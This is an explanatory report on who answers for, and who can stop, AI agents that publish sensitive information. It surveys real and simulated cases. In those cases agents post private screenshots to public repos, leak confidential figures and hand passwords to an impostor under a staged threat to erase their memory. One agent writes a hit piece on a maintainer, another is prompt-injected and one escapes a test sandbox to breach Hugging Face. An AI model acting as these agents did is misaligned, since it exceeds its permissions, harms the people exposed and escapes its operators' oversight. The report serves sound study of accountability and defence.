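# Accountability and shutdown when an autonomous AI publishes sensitive information

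## The parties, the information and what accountability means

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools such as a web browser, files and online accounts, so it can take actions as well as write text. People use agents to write software, handle correspondence and manage documents, often unsupervised for long stretches. Some agents have published things that nobody asked them to publish. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which an agent running on the free software OpenClaw publicly attacked the maintainer of an open-source project after he turned down its code. Outsiders could not tell who was running the agent. Events like this raise the questions of who has to answer for what an agent did and who may shut it down.

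### The parties

An invented case introduces the people and companies involved. A payroll consultant who works alone rents a server and installs a free AI agent program on it. The program uses a commercial language model, which the consultant pays for by use. He gives the agent a login to a client's files and tells it to update the client's personnel records and save a copy on the client's own drive. At two in the morning the upload fails. The agent tries other places to put the file and succeeds in posting it to the consultant's account on a public code-sharing site, where anyone can read it. The file contains the home addresses, salaries, sick notes and union dues of 140 employees, and a letter accusing a warehouse manager of theft.

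A case like this nearly occurred at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt.

| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator: sets the agent running and gives it its task, accounts and permissions | The consultant | The instructions, the permissions and the agent's logs | Change the task, revoke the logins, switch the agent off |
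| Developer: trained the model | The company behind the language model | How the model behaved in training and tests | Retrain the model or stop offering it |
| Model provider: runs the model as a service | Here, the same company | The text going to and from the model, and the paying account | Refuse the account's requests |
| Host: owns the computers that run the agent or store what it publishes | The server company | Who rents the machine, and its traffic | Shut the server down |
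| Platform: the site where the material appears | The code-sharing site | The file and the account that posted it | Delete the file, close the account |

The developer and the model provider are often the same company. They can be different with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because some firms run other people's models for a fee. The European Union's AI Act divides the roles slightly differently. Its "deployer" is roughly the operator, and it adds a role for whoever builds a working system around a model, which in the example means the makers of the free agent program. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the model's maker has the expertise and the money, while the deployer knows the setting in which the model is used. No maker can foresee every risk that arises when someone connects its model to particular tools.

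The evidence is just as scattered. The 140 employees can see a page on a website. The model provider may have a record of the text that led to the posting, but nothing distinguishes it from other customers' traffic. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between the victim, who sees the act but not the account behind it, and the provider, who sees the account but not the act. The paper assumes that the provider's log links each call to a session as well as an account. However, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that the company cannot reliably group requests into sessions when customers connect their own software, or tell whether an action the model ordered took place. Some providers also let business customers turn logging off, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026). The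 paying account is therefore the most reliable evidence a provider is likely to have. If the consultant had run an open-weight model on a machine in his own office, there would be no such account, and no outside company would have seen any of the agent's workings.

### Degrees of autonomy

The more the consultant left to the agent, the less of the posting he chose himself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without its user, and divides it into five levels. At the first, the person plans and drives the work and the agent helps on request. At the second, the two share the planning, and the person can take over any step. At the third, the agent leads but comes back for advice and preferences. At the fourth, it comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action the person marked beforehand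 as needing approval. At the fifth, the person can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The consultant's agent worked while he slept, which puts it at the fourth or fifth level. If it was at the fourth, he could have added publishing to the list of actions that needed approval, and people can ask him why he didn't. An ownerless agent, which is beyond the fifth level, keeps running with no identifiable person or organisation in charge. It may still have an off-switch, but nobody knows who controls it.

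Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is, so even a very capable agent can be designed to ask before each action. If they are right, an operator cannot blame the technology for the agent's autonomy. In practice, though, nobody can sensibly approve each of several hundred steps. In Anthropic's sample of actions requested through its models, some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. New users of the company's coding agent let it run without any approvals in about a fifth of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in more than two fifths, though they also interrupted it more often.

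Approval is a weak safeguard. Users of the same product approve 97% of its permission requests, though this figure alone proves little because most of the requests are harmless. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered fifty or more requests caught about 5%. The testers were probably laxer because they were protecting a practice environment rather than their own files, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, although a record that a person clicked "approve" is good evidence of who had the authority, it is poor evidence that anyone examined the request. The automated check has been the default on Anthropic's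 individual and team plans since August 2026, so another program now approves requests from many agents.

### Which information is sensitive

"Sensitive" covers several kinds of information, and the kind determines who may complain, to whom, and how fast the damage becomes permanent. Personal data is the broadest kind. Utrecht University's *What is personal data?* reproduces the definition in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Nearly everything in the personnel file qualifies. Article 9 of the regulation, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits using a narrower set of data unless an exception applies. That set includes data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, union membership and sexual orientation. The stricter protection therefore applies to the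 sick notes and the union dues but not to the salaries, though employees may mind the exposure of their salaries much more.

Under *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a business's information counts as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been kept secret through reasonable steps by its holder. Suppose the file also sets out how the client calculates its sales commissions. The longer the file stays online, the more likely it is that the formula will become widely known in the trade and no longer be secret. The client may also have to show that it took reasonable care when it gave an outside consultant's agent access to its files.

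Official secrets belong to the state, and in many countries disclosing them is a crime even if no individual is harmed. Other sensitive information consists of private or damaging claims about a person, such as those in the letter about the warehouse manager. If the accusation is false, it harms his reputation and the remedy involves a correction, but he may still have a right to keep a true accusation from the neighbours.

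Even so, the file is not improper in itself, and it is routine in the client's personnel office. Gardhouse and colleagues treat privacy as a matter of whether information moves in keeping with the context it came from, and they find that the AI Act deals poorly with agents that cross between personal and professional settings. An agent's safeguards therefore have to take account of where a file is going as well as what is in it. For this reason, Anthropic's automated check now looks at whether a transfer's destination is public or private.

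### What accountability requires

The definition most used in this field comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European institutions. It describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional body or a journalist. The consequences range from fines to a ruined career, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, may expose a failing and leave parliament to act on it. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, because an actor who cannot face any is merely providing information.

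This sense is narrower than the everyday one, in which an "accountable" company is a conscientious one. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls the everyday sense accountability as a virtue and the narrow one accountability as a mechanism. Openness alone is not enough for the narrow sense. If the consultant put all his logs online, the public could read what happened, but that would not give anyone the standing to question him about it.

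Bovens remarks that among ordinary citizens it is usually clear who has to give the account. With AI agents this is in doubt, so accountability has three parts: somebody must identify the actor, the actor must explain itself to someone entitled to judge, and consequences must be able to follow. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) divide identification into two links, from the action to the agent and from the agent to a legal person. Their own organisations built the Chinese identity system they describe, so they have a stake in it, but the distinction holds regardless, because an observer can trace every action to an anonymous agent and still have nobody to sue. They also warn that the legal person may be a front for somebody else.

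In the OpenClaw case, accountability broke down at this first part. The only actor anyone could identify was the agent, which operated under an invented human identity. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that in some arrangements no amount of effort produces accountability until the arrangement itself changes. They drew this conclusion from existing literature and 27 expert interviews, then tested it on this one case using three public documents, so the case illustrates the conclusion more than it proves it. Still, it suggests that better investigators may not be enough and that somebody may have to change the conditions under which agents run.

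Explanation can also fail when the consultant does appear before a regulator. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists the standards by which the forum judges as an element of accountability, alongside the actor, the forum, the process and the implications. Courts have centuries of practice in judging careless drivers, but almost none in judging whether it was careless to leave an agent unattended overnight with a client's files and a public account. Blame is also hard to assign because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The consultant can blame the model, the model provider can blame the permissions the consultant granted, and the client can blame both the consultant and the provider.

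Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates it from the duty to give reasons. On that account, a person gives reasons first, and the question of blame arises only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The consultant therefore owes the employees an explanation at once, before anyone knows whether he did wrong. Some philosophers think an AI can cause harm for which no person fairly deserves blame, which they call a responsibility gap. Someone might still owe an explanation for that harm.

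Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise remedy it, and the law can impose it with or without fault. Liability and accountability can each exist without the other. An insurer may compensate the employees while nobody explains how the file got out, or a regulator may question the consultant and find that he owes nothing. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, observes that liability affects a model only through the choices organisations make about it. The model has no career or standing to lose, so people bear the consequences.

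### Removing, stopping and withdrawing

"Taking it down" can mean different acts, including removing the file and stopping the agent. Removal deletes the file from the platform but leaves the agent running, and an agent that hasn't finished its task may post the file somewhere else. Stopping the agent ends or suspends its operation, as when the consultant revokes its logins or the host shuts down the server. The file stays online, along with any copies other people have made.

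Withdrawing a model takes it away from everyone who uses it. In 2026, Anthropic briefly suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them and, as DeBardeleben recounts, the company could not verify nationality in real time. Withdrawal would be far too broad a response to the payroll leak. It would cut off every other customer of the model, leave the file where it was, and not stop the consultant from connecting his agent to a competitor's model. A developer also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

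In an emergency, containment comes first, and it can begin before anyone has identified the operator. The platform should take the file down, and whoever can reach the agent should suspend it while keeping the logs, because any later attempt to find the operator will depend on them. In July 2026 an agent in an internal OpenAI test escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chocron and colleagues report that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and that the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations converged. The following sections nonetheless cover who answers for an agent before who may stop it, because an order to stop has to be addressed to somebody.

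## How AI agents come to publish what they should not

In the invented payroll case, an upload failed and the agent put the file somewhere else. Agents also publish sensitive information for other reasons, and the reason determines who could have prevented it. If an agent was working around a missing feature, the company behind the tool could have added that feature, but a better tool would not have helped if a stranger talked the agent into giving up its passwords.

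The known cases and experiments fall into four groups, according to what the agent was doing when it disclosed the information.

| What the agent was doing | Was publishing part of its task? | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round an obstacle in ordinary work | No, it was a means of finishing the work | The operator, by barring the agent from creating public pages; the platform, by offering a private way to do the same thing |
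| Writing something for publication | Yes, but without the confidential content | The operator, by limiting what the agent can read and checking the text before it goes out |
| Reporting apparent wrongdoing | No, the agent chose to disclose | The developer, through training; the operator, through its instructions and the agent's access to outside email |
| Responding to pressure or a false story | No | The operator, by keeping secrets away from an agent that strangers can reach |

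In the documented leaks at real companies, agents exposed information by making mistakes during legitimate work. The evidence that agents deliberately try to expose wrongdoing comes from simulations. Someone who finds company files on a public page and knows nothing else should therefore first suspect a mistake.

### Getting round an obstacle

The clearest real example is in *PixelLeak*, which the security firm Glow published in September 2026. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images that anyone could download from GitHub, the code-sharing site. The images were in over 900 repositories, which are online folders for a project's files. They came from developers at more than 300 organisations, including banks and other financial firms, health care companies, government bodies and a leading AI developer.

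In each case that Glow investigated, a developer made a harmless request, asking an agent to change how a screen looked and show colleagues the result. The agent altered the code, took pictures of the screen before and after, and opened a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues review before they accept it. *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains that GitHub lets people add pictures to a pull request through a web browser, but these agents worked through typed commands, and GitHub's command program could add only text. Saving the pictures among the project's private files would not have helped, because GitHub fetches images for display without logging in, so reviewers would have seen broken links. The agent therefore created a new public repository, put the pictures there and linked to them from the private pull request. This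 let the reviewers see the pictures, but it also made them visible to everyone else.

Glow reproduced the sequence in its laboratory with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and a version of the game Minesweeper. In its written reasoning, the agent listed two requirements: reviewers had to see the images, and the private project could contain only its one web page. It concluded that the images had to go elsewhere and wrote, "so I created a new public repo". In the passage Glow quotes, the agent carefully considered whether reviewers could open the images but never considered who else could. Glow calls this reasoning representative of agents at many of the affected organisations, though the quoted passage comes from a single laboratory run.

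Some of the images contained sensitive information. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent checked a repair to a billing screen and published screenshots containing a utility company's billing records. At a financial firm, the images showed an internal console for moving money and a withdrawal screen for a named client. The manufacturer's security team had not noticed the leak, and the screenshots were still online when Glow got in touch. The agent had run on an employee's laptop and used the employee's personal GitHub account, so nothing appeared on the company's own GitHub pages. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username. Scanners that look for leaked passwords were little help because they read text, not images.

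The workaround also spread. At one software vendor, agents serving several engineers began to publish review screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a "skill", a set of stored instructions that an agent follows whenever a similar task comes up. This made an improvised mistake routine without the engineers ever having to make a decision about it. The agents went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with summaries of features that the company had not yet released.

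However, not all 13,000 images reflect an agent's own choice. In about a third of the affected organisations, developers were using gitshot, a small free tool that publishes screenshots for code review. Agents found the tool on their own at several large organisations, but elsewhere a person may have installed it. Glow has a commercial interest in finding leaks, but the images were real, and the company began contacting the organisations on 9 September.

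GitHub could have removed the obstacle by letting its command-line program attach pictures. Employers could have blocked agents from creating public repositories, but they would have had to do it on the laptop or in the agent's permissions, because a setting on the company's GitHub account has no effect on an employee's personal one. The makers of agent programs could also have them check whether a destination is public, as Anthropic has done.

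The sign to look for in the agent's log is a failed or impossible step followed immediately by a new public location. The agent's final message to its user may not indicate any problem. If a company doesn't have the log, Glow advises it to start by searching the personal accounts of everyone who has contributed to its private code, including people who have left. The search has to cover files attached to software releases, because these do not appear in a repository's ordinary file list.

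An agent that meets an obstacle can expose sensitive information without creating a new public page. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant could not find a configuration file, so it gathered the computer's stored settings instead and exposed working passwords. An investigator would have to establish separately whether anyone outside the company could read them. Journalists often use "leak" in headlines for both exposure and publication, although only publication puts the information in front of strangers.

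### Publishing the wrong content

In other cases the agent was supposed to publish something but included material it should not have. Lukasz Olejnik describes a small real example in *When your AI agent publishes internal data*. Olejnik runs ClawdINT, a website where AI agents research current events and post assessments. About a week after the site opened, an agent running on OpenClaw posted a well-made analysis that drew on a cybersecurity firm's internal threat intelligence platform. The agent apparently had access to that platform as well as the open web. Someone from the organisation behind the platform asked Olejnik to remove the post, and he did so immediately.

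The agent marked its source correctly and handled the internal material competently as research, but failed to keep it confidential. Olejnik argues that the agent did what its designers intended but had broader access than anyone meant to give it, and that agents will combine whatever sources they can reach unless someone sets explicit limits. He asks whether agents need an equivalent of the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels security professionals use to show how widely a document may be shared.

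A test by the data security company Cyberhaven suggests that labels would not be enough. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), researchers built an imitation of a company's marketing department and told agents to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read internal documents with relevant figures, including confidential board papers and customer data. In 87 of 100 runs, they made confidential information public. They released some of it in whole files and some as figures and statements that they had extracted and worked into new text. A safeguard that only stops marked files from leaving the company would miss the extracted material.

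The five models tested were DeepSeek, Kimi K3, Qwen, Claude and GPT-6.1, according to 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), a news report in Chinese. The three open-weight models disclosed confidential information in 57 of their 60 runs, and in 16 runs they made entire confidential files public. That leaves 30 disclosures in 40 runs for Claude and GPT-6.1 together, which is a lower rate, but still a high one.

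Business Quarter also reports how agents consulted a simulated user, which was programmed to answer every request for permission by telling the agent to use its own judgement. In 69 of the 87 disclosures, the agent never mentioned the confidential material to the user. In 54, it published before the user had replied to anything, so a firm "no" could have prevented at most the other 33. Asking for approval can prevent a disclosure only if the agent mentions the confidential material and waits for an answer.

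The 87% figure cannot be generalized to ordinary offices, because Cyberhaven used one imaginary company and one task, which pushed agents towards including as much as possible. An automated system classified the results. People reviewed 29 runs, confirmed that confidential information had become public in all of them, and agreed with the system's classification in 26. Cyberhaven also sells data protection, and on 5 November it announced a product for controlling agents' use of data (Cyberhaven, 2026), less than three weeks before the test results reached the press. The test did not include the product, so the results do not show whether it works.

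Other tests, also in artificial settings, had similar results. *Computer-Use Agents Overshare by Default* (Crosley) reports on a June 2026 test in which 11 of 15 leading agents leaked private information in more than half the scenarios, although nobody was attacking them. *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (LeadDev, 2026) gives violation rates of up to 51% for agents doing office work, and reports that more capable models leaked more. Part of the reason may be how researchers measure safety. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) points out in work with its Korean counterpart that an agent that fails at its task can look safe because it never gets as far as leaking anything. A more capable agent can find, understand and use the board papers, so it has more chances to leak them.

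Crosley thinks agents publish sensitive information because, in trying to be helpful, they cannot tell which information belongs in the setting where they are working. If so, clearer labels should help. But Cyberhaven's agents often noted that material was confidential and then published it anyway, which suggests that they put finishing the report ahead of confidentiality. Accounts of the test differ on how plainly the agents were warned. Business Quarter reports only that the sensitive documents were identified as confidential, whereas 商傳媒 reports that the instructions themselves demanded confidentiality. If they did, the result is worse, because the agents disregarded an order as well as a label. Either way, it is safer to keep confidential files out of reach of an agent that can publish, or to have a person check the finished text against its sources.

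Disclosures of this kind appear where the agent was supposed to publish and in the format its operator asked for, so the log may show no failures. The investigator should compare the published text with the files the agent opened, looking for distinctive figures and phrases rather than copied documents. A correct citation of an internal source, as in the ClawdINT post, is a strong sign of an honest mistake, since someone hiding a leak would be unlikely to name its source.

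### Deliberate disclosure

Agents in simulations have also sent information to outsiders because it appeared to show wrongdoing. An early and well-known example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. According to the company's test report, quoted in Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, the model would frequently take "very bold action" when its users were engaged in egregious wrongdoing, it had access to a command line, and its instructions contained something like "take initiative". In those cases it sometimes locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. Radical Compliance notes that the testers had given the model freedoms that the standard version did not allow.

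Anthropic later examined the behaviour across the industry with Petri, a free tool for testing models in invented situations. Anthropic explains that a researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, an AI auditor acts it out with the model under test, which can use simulated tools, and another model scores the transcript. People then review the most worrying transcripts. In the first large trial, in October 2025, the company tested 14 models in 111 scenarios. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025) reports that every model showed problems of some kind, but the trial also covered deception and help with terrorism, so those problems did not necessarily involve whistleblowing.

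In the whistleblowing part of the work, models acted as agents inside fictional organisations and found evidence of misconduct. According to The Decoder, whether they disclosed it depended heavily on how much autonomy their instructions gave them and how involved the organisation's leaders were. Some models tried to report conduct that the scenario explicitly described as harmless. Anyone who receives a disclosure from an agent therefore has to check the accusation as well as the leak, because the agent may have reacted to typical signs of a scandal, such as secret documents and worried employees, when nothing was wrong.

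More recent simulations give conflicting results. In July 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised this with the leadership, and a simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, looked at the evidence and told it to stop. Claude kept raising the alarm, then coached an employee on how to blow the whistle. An investigator who looked only at what the agent itself had sent could easily miss that it had helped a person to disclose information.

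*I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports the opposite behaviour, in which agents working for a company covered up fraud and violent crime. It also notes that when the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model would report crimes to the Chinese or American authorities without telling its user, they did not specify what the model ought to do. Without such a standard, it is hard to call either reporting or not reporting a malfunction, because a company that wants agents never to contact outsiders would grade the same transcript differently from one that wants them to report serious crimes.

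Together, the simulations suggest that models are not consistently inclined to expose or conceal wrongdoing. Much depends on the role and freedom people give them. The results are weak evidence of how often models would do either in practice, because researchers write the scenarios to provoke the behaviour. The nearest real event is the OpenClaw agent's public attack on the maintainer who had rejected its code, but that agent was complaining about the rejection, not reporting a crime.

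An AI agent might deliberately disclose information for reasons other than the public interest. In earlier simulations, Anthropic found that leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. The company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but this does not establish that the same models have become safer with company secrets.

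The recipient shows whether a disclosure was deliberate. An agent reporting misconduct writes to a regulator, a journalist or the police and explains why, while an agent working around a technical obstacle puts a file wherever it will open. Investigators may also find in the log that the reporting agent raised the matter internally first. They should obtain the operator's standing instructions early, since whoever wrote a phrase such as "take initiative" bears some of the responsibility. The reasoning the agent wrote while working is also useful, but it may not be a full account of what caused the action.

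### Pressure and false stories

Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026) describes an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis. They built an agent on OpenClaw and gave it real email and social media accounts and a payment card to see what it would do. It named itself Cassandra, and they called it Cass. Over about two weeks, it often did more than anyone had asked. When they told it to report a pothole, it filed a complaint and also wrote to Fry's member of parliament, signing the letter with her name.

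The team next had Cass run an online mug shop and told it that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by nine in the morning. Cass sent many messages and posts. It wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, explaining that it was an AI facing deletion, and contacted the Science Museum in London. It sold nothing. The deadline led to a lot of unwanted publicity, but it was not what made Cass reveal its secrets.

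In a WhatsApp group, the team introduced a software engineer called George and told Cass not to share anything sensitive with him. George was Fry, using another phone. He claimed that someone was about to wipe the agent's memory and that it could be restored only if Cass disclosed everything it had. Cass gave him usernames, passwords and the keys that give programs access to paid online services, then posted them on a public website.

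The headline's explanation, that Cass acted to save itself, is possible but not established. Both episodes involved a threat to the agent's memory, but posting passwords would not have sold a mug, whereas George had presented disclosure as the way to avert the threat. Cass may have given weight to its own survival, or it may have accepted a plausible instruction from someone in the conversation. One run is not enough to tell which, and the team staged the deception. But the accounts and passwords were real, so the run is stronger evidence that such a leak can happen than a simulation would be, though it does not show how often one would happen.

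Maginnis blames the combination of access to private data, access to the internet, and exposure to instructions from people the agent should not trust. Prevention therefore depends mainly on the operator. The team had already tried the easiest measure, an explicit order not to tell George anything, and it failed, but an agent cannot reveal a password it cannot read, however convincing the story it is told.

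The false story can also come from a web page or document that the agent reads, rather than from someone in a chat. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, planted messages on a simulated public noticeboard and gave agents from four companies routine tasks there. In 512 sessions the message called for something harmful. In one of the four tasks, it told the agent to post a private filename on the board and hide the disclosure from the user. The agents did harm in only six of the 512 sessions. That is far less often than Cass's behaviour might suggest, but half of the messages were in a simple cipher that the agents often failed to decode, and the researchers had told the agents that what they read was not an instruction.

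Across all the sessions, including a smaller follow-up set, agents posted the private filename only seven times. Each time they still answered the user's question correctly, so a person who read just the answers would have found nothing wrong. Guey and colleagues also found a simple precaution, which was to add one sentence asking agents to tell their users about messages meant for another AI. With harmful messages in plain text, agents did so in 16 of 128 sessions without the sentence and in 127 of 128 with it.

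Real agents do encounter hostile instructions, and an operator can expose an agent to them just by installing a stranger's add-on. The security company OX Security surveyed more than 540,000 pieces of software and add-ons, including the small programs that connect agents to outside data. 商傳媒 reports that 22% of the connecting programs flagged as suspicious contained planted instructions or tampered tools, and that 44% of the flagged skill packages told the agent to send data elsewhere. These percentages cover only the flagged items, and they don't measure how often data leaked.

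When an investigator suspects manipulation, the most useful evidence is whatever the agent read shortly before the disclosure. That could be a message whose sender claimed urgency or authority, a web page with text addressed to AI systems, or a recently installed skill. The operator should save copies before cleaning up, because whoever wrote the text may be more to blame than anyone who ran the agent, and the text may be the only trace of them.

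## Finding out who is behind an agent

An investigator tracing a leaked file or a hostile article usually starts with the account that posted it. The platform, the host and the model provider each have some record of their customer, but that record leads to a person only if the company checked the customer's name and will hand it over, willingly or under a court order. Even then, the name doesn't show whether the agent acted alone, its operator told it what to write, or a person was posing as an agent.

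### The MJ Rathbun case

The OpenClaw agent that attacked software maintainer Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 called itself MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, writes that an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement that was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

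According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*, nobody could tell from what was then online whether Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. The news site Ars Technica added to the confusion by publishing quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. In a post copied in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh admitted that he did not know with confidence what had happened and asked for an analysis of when the account was active.

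A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to trace the account's activity using GitHub's public records. Shambaugh published the result on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and the attack on him appeared eight hours into that run. No one person types steadily for 59 hours, so the pattern is good evidence that software was doing the routine work. It doesn't show that the software was unsupervised, because the operator could have sent it an instruction at any point. The timing also didn't reveal where the operator lived. Shambaugh plotted the activity by time of day, but the agent was often replying to other people, and he concluded that the plot mostly reflected the habits of American users.

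The writing also suggested that an AI wrote the posts. The agent researched Shambaugh and produced one post of about a thousand words after another, faster than a person could have by hand. The posts contained obvious factual errors and many usual marks of AI prose, such as bold text and short lead-in questions. A later statement from the operator rambled and had spelling mistakes. Its apostrophes were curly, while those in the agent's posts were straight, which suggests that someone wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it in. These differences indicate that an AI wrote the attack and a person wrote the statement. They don't show who chose the target, because a person who asks a chatbot for a hostile article gets the same kind of prose.

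### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. A later instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's explanation that Rathbun was a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work, and mostly sent it very short messages. When it reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

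The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Between the two denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably missing the word "not", so an investigator should not treat it as a confession. The denials are also weak evidence, because the operator had an obvious interest in playing down their own part.

To guard against false claims of ownership, Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts, which only someone who controlled the account could do. The operator showed similar control by publishing the statement on the agent's blog. Controlling an account proves a connection to the agent but doesn't reveal the person's name.

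The operator's most useful disclosure was the agent's instruction file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw uses this text file to describe the agent's personality, and the agent reads it at the start of each session and is allowed to rewrite it. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right, to champion free speech, and not to leak private material. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. Shambaugh thinks these plain instructions could explain the attack even if nobody specifically ordered it.

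However, the file does not show who wrote each line. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, and others resemble AI writing. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added. The agent had posted its own copy, which matched the operator's except that the last few lines were missing. The match makes it less likely that the operator invented the file afterwards, but the operator could also post to the agent's blog. A dated history of every change would have been much better evidence, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward.

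Asking the agent was not a reliable way to identify its operator. In one comment, Rathbun wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh advises against putting much weight on the comment. A model can generate a fluent account of its origins even without accurate information about them.

The operator had also made the agent hard to trace. It ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see all of the agent's work. If an investigator had persuaded one provider to search its records, the provider would have found only fragments, though these would still have been useful because each provider has its own customer account. The investigator would also have had to work out which companies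 to ask.

The operator's six-day wait before coming forward is ambiguous. Shambaugh counts the wait as evidence that the attack was not an accident the operator regretted, but counts coming forward at all as evidence that it was. Embarrassment, curiosity or indifference could each explain the delay. The operator's conduct after publication is clearer. By the operator's own account, the agent reported the bad reaction and the operator replied only that it "should act more professional". Even if the agent wrote the attack unaided, the operator chose to keep the agent running and leave the article online.

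### Shambaugh's three explanations

Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator's instruction, review or approval. In that case, he left open whether the operator had written a combative instruction file or the agent had gradually edited its own file into one. He thought it 20% likely that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it, and 5% likely that a person wrote the article by hand or prompted a chatbot for it, with no agent involved.

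These odds are the judgement of Shambaugh, who was the target of the attack. He couldn't calculate them because there were no earlier cases to show how often each kind of event happens. The 5% may be too low. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but that figure may include people who merely prompted a real agent. A hoaxer could also have had a financial motive, since someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists created it.

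All three explanations involve a person, whose identity the public still doesn't know. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. After he asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to keep the account online as a public record, the agent stopped posting.

Shambaugh argues that an agent's exact degree of autonomy matters less than people think, because personalised attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace whether or not a person ordered them. That is right for anyone defending against such attacks. But the degree of autonomy matters a good deal when judging the operator, because deliberately ordering an attack is worse than carelessly leaving an agent unsupervised.

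### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company had much better records than Shambaugh did, but it still did not know whose agents they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had stopped the intrusion, informed the police and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, but could not tell which model had been used, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

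| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, source unknown |
| 17 | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour in one of its internal tests |
| 20 | The two companies compare findings and discover the connection |
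| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

These dates come from the two companies. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts OpenAI's first contact a day earlier, on 16 July, based on a talk the company gave in August.

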